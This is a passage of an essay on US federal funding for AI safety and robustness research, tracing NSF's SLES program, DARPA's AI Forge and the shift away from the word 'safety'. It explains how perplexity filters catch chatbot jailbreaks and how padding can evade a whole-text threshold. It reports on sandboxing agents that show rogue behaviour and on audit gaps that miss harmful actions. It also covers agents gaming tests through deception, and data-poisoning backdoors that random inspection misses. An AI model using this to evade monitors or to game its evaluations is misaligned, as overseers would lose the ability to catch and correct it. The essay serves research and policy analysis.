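Their detector measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model gives each word, or piece of a word, a probability p based on what came before. For a text of n pieces,

log perplexity = −(1/n) × (sum of log p over all the pieces)

The result is 3.0 for ordinary words with a probability of about 1 in 20 each, and 8.5 for a meaningless string whose pieces each have a probability of 1 in 5,000. A filter with a threshold of 5 would catch the meaningless string if it appeared alone, but 20 ordinary words followed by 10 strange ones average 4.8 and would pass. Jain and colleagues therefore also checked texts in short sections, which would catch the last ten words.

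Both versions of the filter caught nearly all the automated attacks in the tests. They also flagged an average of 6 to 9 percent of ordinary requests, which is too many for a service that refuses every request it flags. When another model reworded each request before it reached one chatbot, the attack's success rate fell from 79 percent to 5 percent, the same as with no attack. The quality of the chatbot's answers to ordinary requests also fell, by about 10 percent.

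Adversarial training, the main defense in image research, hardly helped. Image researchers create new attacks at every step of training, but Jain and colleagues couldn't, because creating one strong attack on a language model could take hours. They trained the models on harmful requests written by people instead, and 95 or 96 percent of the automated attacks still succeeded.

The group changed its research subject more than its wording. It needed new test data, a new way to limit the attacker and different defenses, although its members already knew which kinds of defense to try. They mention the "security and safety" of language models in their introduction, but mostly write about security, as DARPA had in GARD.

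### What researchers and officials said

NSF's leaders wanted SLES to affect the field's attitudes as well as its budget. In NSF's announcement of the first awards, its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said the agency's commitment "sends a clear message to the AI research community". NSF's Michael Littman wanted software developers to learn from failed projects as civil engineers do, but said "that culture hasn't made it all the way into software", according to GovCIO Media & Research.

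Some researchers saw the program as support for work they were already doing. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023), a paper on the field's research needs, lists SLES among the federal programs that support robustness research, alongside older cybersecurity programs.

Nikolai Matni of the University of Pennsylvania was unusually open about choosing a definition. He told Mallon that the Pennsylvania team "took a slightly different tack" and applied NSF's term "end-to-end" safety to the whole process of designing and using a system, rather than to the whole system. The team would train a robot for predictable problems, partly with adversarial training, then collect data on unexpected problems during use and return to the design. Matni said he was "okay with losing a few robots" as long as the robot eventually succeeded.

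That definition let the team describe a cycle of learning and redesign as safety, but the project also raised a new technical question. Matni wanted a theory of "safety rich data" that would measure how much a robot learns about avoiding failure from each experience. For example, a four-legged robot learns much more from slipping on oil than from another hour on flat ground. Matni also said that people were already doing versions of the proposed work "ad hoc all over the place", so the award may have paid for doing existing work more systematically.

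Zhao and Zhang told Adams that safety for language models was "an important long-term research topic" and that they planned to ask NSF for more money when the grant ended. Researchers outside SLES also use "robustness" and "safety" together. Ming Shao, who won a CAREER grant of nearly $500,000, told UMass Lowell, "We want to make AI models more robust and safe." In an article about a grant to Birhanu Eshete, the University of Michigan-Dearborn called robustness "intimately tied up with" safety and security.

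None of these researchers said that they had adopted "safety" to win a grant, and no other robustness researcher is known to have said so publicly. This is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because most of the statements come from articles by the researchers' own universities, where few people would admit to choosing a word for money. Some nanotechnology researchers did admit to choosing their label for money, but only after it had been fashionable for several years.

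### Other reasons to say "safety"

Researchers had begun to classify robustness as safety well before NSF's call. *AI safety* (2020), a survey of the field's publications, included adversarial robustness as a topic and found papers on it by searching for "adversarial examples", so a paper could count toward AI safety without using the word "safety". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the number of papers in their broader sample had been growing since 2016, a year before DARPA started Assured Autonomy. They attributed part of the growth to the spread of deep learning.

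ChatGPT's influence is harder to separate from the call's, because OpenAI released the chatbot only three months before NSF invited SLES proposals. Mallon's article about the Pennsylvania award begins with ChatGPT and its competitors. Jain and colleagues start from the spread of language models and don't mention a federal call. Chatbots gave robustness researchers a new kind of failure to study, where an attacker gets a model to produce something harmful instead of a wrong label. "Safety" is a natural word for preventing that, and AI companies were already using it. The companies also supplied some of the vocabulary and data. Jain and colleagues cite a 2022 Anthropic paper when they refer to "red teaming", and they took their human-written harmful requests from the same work. That paper was published more than a year before President Biden's executive order.

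Private funders supported some of the same laboratories at about the same time. Open Philanthropy supported Goldstein's group, the Center for AI Safety supported the one at Carnegie Mellon, and Schmidt Sciences funded Li. Schmidt Sciences' page *Sharon Li* lists her in a program called "AI Safety Science". A later version of the page calls the program "Science of Trustworthy AI" but introduces Li's research in the same words.

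The best test would compare SLES winners with rejected applicants, as Mancuso and Broström did for Swedish grants. Outsiders can't make this comparison because NSF treats proposals as confidential and publishes abstracts only for those it funds. NSF has the rejected proposals, and the terms of the call allowed Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures to see them too. None of the three is known to have published such a study.

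## What did federal calls keep after the government dropped the word "safety"?

Federal calls kept most of the research problems. Through AI Forge, a program DARPA and NSF announced in June 2026, university teams can ask for money to defend models against attackers, to explain why a model behaved as it did, and to stop AI agents from pursuing goals nobody intended. DARPA's guide for applicants contains the word "unsafe" once and "safety" not at all. But AI Forge serves agencies that want to use AI in war and intelligence, and that purpose affects which problems qualify and what counts as a good answer. No awards appear to be public yet, so the evidence covers only what the government asked for.

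### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, the month after it took "Safety" out of the name of NIST's AI institute. The plan called for a program to advance "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness", according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text. DARPA would lead the program, working with NSF and NIST's renamed center.

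The administration reasoned that developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes the model hard to predict and therefore hard to use in defense or other work "where lives are at stake". It concluded that research would help the country use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security. Someone worried about AI safety could accept the same reasoning and conclude that the military should wait.

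The plan also proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security vulnerabilities. This would count as red-teaming under President Biden's 2023 order. In the same plan, the administration listed cancelling that order among its achievements, so it was willing to keep a practice the order had promoted.

### Fifteen challenges

DARPA chose the research problems together with the people who build and use AI systems. In January 2026 it held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, and other officials. DARPA does not mention universities among the participants, although universities were to do the research. The call for NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) program, by contrast, had taken some of its wording from an academic paper.

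DARPA released the resulting guide on June 1. It lists 15 challenges, five in each of the three areas. The same day, DARPA asked universities to describe their capabilities by June 22, so that it could compile a directory of interested universities. This request for information offered no funding. Nearly 130 universities responded, which DARPA took as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand" for the program. Responding committed a university to very little, so the number is mainly evidence that universities wanted to hear about funding.

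In interpretability, DARPA wants to know what causes a model's decisions. Suppose a model that searches satellite photographs for missile launchers responds strongly to long shadows. This correlation doesn't show that the shadows cause its answers, so a researcher could suppress the part of the network that detects shadows and check whether the answers change as predicted. Other challenges involve tracing, without access to the model's internals, a failure that appears only after hundreds of steps, and checking scientific results from AI systems that have more knowledge than the experts reviewing the results.

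DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". The stated purpose is to provide evidence that today's models behave reliably within known bounds, and to prepare to keep more capable ones under human control. DARPA attributes many AI failures to misspecified or misgeneralized goals. It wants models that recognize the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high.

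One control challenge concerns sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can do in case it cannot be trusted. DARPA mentions an automated scientist that "exhibits rogue behavior" and could cause physical or digital harm. It suggests that a person or program approve only the riskiest actions in advance and audit the others later, because checking everything takes too long. If an agent takes 10,000 actions in an hour and each check takes two seconds, approving every action would add more than five and a half hours of waiting. Approving only 1 percent would add 200 seconds. The operator could then audit a random 5 percent of the rest. But if 20 of the unapproved actions were harmful, the audit would miss all 20 about 36 percent of the time, and the operator would find any it did catch only after the damage was done.

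DARPA is ambivalent about how much certainty to demand in this challenge. It asks for "provably secure-by-construction sandboxes", but later asks for the strongest evidence of security that practical trade-offs allow.

Another challenge is to predict how agents will behave in use. DARPA warns that an agent may learn to recognize a test and game it, and proposes red-teaming to look for "deception and goal drift". Around the same time, NIST removed red-teaming from the list of expertise it sought for its AI consortium. Parts of the government therefore still accepted both the term "red-teaming" and the concern about deceptive AI.

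AI Forge's robustness challenges go well beyond GARD, DARPA's earlier program on adversarial attacks. GARD barred its researchers from inventing new attacks for their work. The AI Forge challenges call for defenses that hold up against an opponent who adapts, including an AI system that sends thousands of probing attacks a second. Applicants can also work on groups of agents in which an enemy controls some members.

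Both programs address poisoned training data, but the size of modern datasets has made it harder to find. DARPA notes that a small, constant number of altered files can create a backdoor. Suppose 200 are enough in a collection of a billion files. An inspector who checked a million files at random would have about an 82 percent chance of finding none of the altered ones. DARPA therefore asks for training methods that limit the influence of any suspect portion of the data, and for tests that reveal a backdoor's effects even if nobody can find the files.

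### How the money is to flow

AI Forge money reaches a laboratory through an intermediary. A university joins the program's forum, which also includes AI companies and government agencies. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers it, sends members the call for proposals and passes their submissions to a Governing Council. The council invites some teams to a Pitch Day and chooses the winners, and Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winner's university. An award, which DARPA calls a Project Venture, lasts 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the council. GovSignals, which runs the program's online platform, describes this process in *About AI Forge*.

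Of the 13 government sponsors listed on that page, only NSF and NIST's center are outside the military and intelligence agencies. GovSignals does not name the council's members.

The program manager, Matthew Marge, told universities in June to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first cycle capped each project at $1.5 million, including overhead but not cloud computing. The maximum SLES award is the same, but SLES winners could spread the money over four years, or $375,000 a year. AI Forge projects last one year, so a team can spend up to four times as much per year.

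The rules also restrict who can compete. A university may submit one proposal per cycle, on one challenge, and if it submits several, only the first that meets the requirements is reviewed. The University of Illinois took part in two first-round SLES projects but can lead only one AI Forge proposal per cycle, though its researchers can join other universities' teams. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident. An H-1B visa holder can be a technical lead, but all foreign participants, including permanent residents, need approval before the pitch stage.

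DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months, so the list will probably have changed twice by the time a project ends. A laboratory new to the field would have trouble hiring people, learning the literature and producing a demonstration in a year, so the schedule favors groups that already have suitable methods. Economists who studied earlier calls found that targeted money mostly attracts scientists already close to the topic. AI Forge seems likely to do the same, which would make it better at choosing among existing projects than at drawing researchers into new ones.

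In late August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges, active Project Ventures or published outcomes. It described the first cycle's budget cap in the past tense, so the first call had probably closed. Of the 15 universities in the first round of SLES projects, all but Princeton, South Carolina and Augusta were among the participants. Only three of the 15 had been on the first member list of NIST's safety consortium. This suggests that dropping "safety" did not drive away most of the universities that had won money under that name, although the researchers may be different.

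### The second list

By late November the program had a second list, with nine challenges instead of 15. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* shows two in interpretability, three in control, two in adversarial robustness and two in a new area, AI assurance. The page still listed a schedule as due on October 23, a month after that date. No later count of institutions or announcement of an award appears to be public.

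Interpretability and robustness each went from five headings to two. In June, the robustness headings included separate challenges on poisoned data, groups of agents, systems that keep learning, and benchmarks. The new list's two robustness headings cover preserving a mission against adaptive adversaries and keeping AI secure and available "through compromise and disruption". These are broad enough to include some of the earlier topics. Under control, DARPA and its partners gave a separate heading to AI systems that do research and run experiments on their own. The June guide had discussed such systems mainly as a use for sandboxes.

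Half of the new assurance area came from interpretability, where the fifth challenge had been checking the work of superhuman AI scientists. The goal of the other half, to "maintain defensible mission assurance over time", resembles the continual assurance that DARPA wanted from its Assured Autonomy program in 2017. Both require engineers to keep re-evaluating their evidence as the system and its surroundings change.

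However, the main claim that the evidence supports may be different. In the earlier program's aircraft demonstration, the system stopped when its camera became unreliable, which was a success because the aircraft did not hit anything. If the claim is that an aircraft will finish a reconnaissance flight, stopping is a failure. A good assurance case for a mission should include safety, but it also has to account for how caution can keep the mission from being completed.

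### Three calls compared

| | GARD, 2019 | SLES, 2023 | AI Forge, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | The whole subject | Excluded | One of three research areas |
| Natural distribution shift | General noise excluded | Included | Part of other challenges, with none of its own |
| Unintended goals | Outside its subject | Included as a kind of silent failure | Named as a main problem in AI control |
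| Interpretability | Theory of what makes models vulnerable | Welcome as one method | One of three research areas |
| Required evidence | Accuracy recovered under known attacks, with numerical targets | An end-to-end property with stated assumptions, backed by proof or experiment | Tests and records that officials can use to approve a system; no numerical targets |
| Words for the aim | Robustness, defense, security | Safety | Reliability, security, mission assurance |

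AI Forge is the only one of the three calls that accepts work on both attackers and unintended goals. A group that studies how to trick chatbots can now apply there with a defense against attackers, a proposal NSF would have had to turn away in 2023.

Research on ordinary distribution shift has a less secure place. In the June guide, such shift matters because it can make a learned goal go wrong, or because a system that keeps learning might mistake an attack for a harmless change. Suppose a surveillance drone updates its model every day and its images start to show white ground. It may be winter, or someone may be altering the images, and DARPA wants a method that can tell the difference. A team that only wanted the drone to work in snow would have to present snow as a change in "operational context" and explain how the drone would detect conditions it couldn't handle.

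### "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 the government also began dropping the term "artificial intelligence". In Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead. According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order covers correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other materials that are not laws.

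AI companies usually use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses people in nearly every field. Trump defined the federal term, "super intelligence", as everything that US law already calls artificial intelligence, including any machine-based system that makes predictions for goals people set. That definition covers an image classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That period ended on November 28, and Giella was still quoting the old definition on December 6.

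NSF followed the order only in part. On its *Super Intelligence* page, NSF now says it has invested in "super intelligence research since the early 1960s", although no field had that name then. NSF explains in a notice that it is updating its communications because of the order. The page still lists the National AI Research Institutes and the National AI Research Resource under their old names, and its link for finding "funding in SI" searches for "artificial intelligence".

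No public rule from NSF or DARPA appears to require applicants to use the new term, "Super Intelligence" (SI), and the executive order is addressed to federal agencies. The law firm Wiley notes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order does not alter existing grants and contracts, but expects agencies to start using "SI" in new calls for proposals. AI Forge has kept its name and the names of its research areas, although its website uses the new name of NIST's center, which includes "Super Intelligence".

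Recent awards also suggest that researchers can still write "AI". When the Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", half of the 12 projects listed from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names, according to Giella. The researchers may have chosen those names before the order, but the department published them anyway. Some applicants may adopt "SI" even if no rule requires it, especially since Trump has called people who keep using the old term "the enemy". Because the two terms have the same federal definition, switching would only relabel the research, without providing any information about it.

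### The same problems, chosen for a different purpose

There is fairly strong evidence that federal calls kept the substance of safety research after dropping the word. NSF's safety call had only a phrase about systems that competently achieve the wrong objective, whereas AI Forge devotes a whole research area to control. The 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues, which had influenced NSF's call, has four parts. AI Forge clearly covers two of them, robustness and monitoring, and much of a third, alignment. Officials had practical reasons to keep these topics, since an agent that misinterprets its goal could leak the Pentagon's classified files.

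It is less surprising that work on adversarial attacks remained, because DARPA had funded it in 2019 without calling it safety. The topics that came in under NSF's safety program are a better test. Of these, unintended goals, monitoring and inspection of a model's internal logic all remained. Ordinary distribution shift remained only as part of other problems, and the guide omits the uses NSF had listed in medicine, criminal justice and finance.

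The opposing argument is that a national-security purpose changes the research even when the technical terms stay the same. The clearest example is DARPA's challenge on continual learning. A system that learns in use is exposed to poisoned data, and one cautious answer is to freeze it until somebody can check the updates. DARPA rules this out, taking the position that the "operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". Researchers can study how to reduce the risk, but a proposal to show that the risk is too high would not answer the challenge. DARPA also asks for controls that do not degrade mission performance in several other challenges, so a safeguard that makes a system much slower would score badly.

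The people these programs consider have changed too. At the 2025 workshop for SLES researchers, participants counted a system's effects on its users as one kind of safety. In AI Forge, the users are mostly operators, analysts and officials who approve systems. The guide does not discuss protecting civilians near a drone strike, though they could benefit from a more reliable drone.

NSF's attitude to capabilities has shifted as well. Its 2023 call, SLES, excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance. In NSF's announcement of AI Forge, assistant director Erwin Gianchandani said the program would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security. A press quotation has less force than a rule in a call for proposals, but this description would have fit SLES poorly.

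The second argument can be overstated. DARPA also wants evaluations that give certification officials credible evidence, which could lead an official to reject a weapon. A method for detecting deception in a military agent might work just as well on a commercial one, and AI Forge encourages teams to release their results under open-source licenses, which would let anyone use the methods outside the military.

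Each argument is right about part of the research. Most of the methods have survived, so a group working on attacks, interpretability or control would need to change little besides its examples. The range of problems has narrowed, which matters more for the engineers who dominated SLES. In 2023, a team that wanted a delivery robot to avoid pedestrians in fog could have described that work truthfully to NSF. To apply to AI Forge, it would need to find a military use for the same research or choose a different problem.
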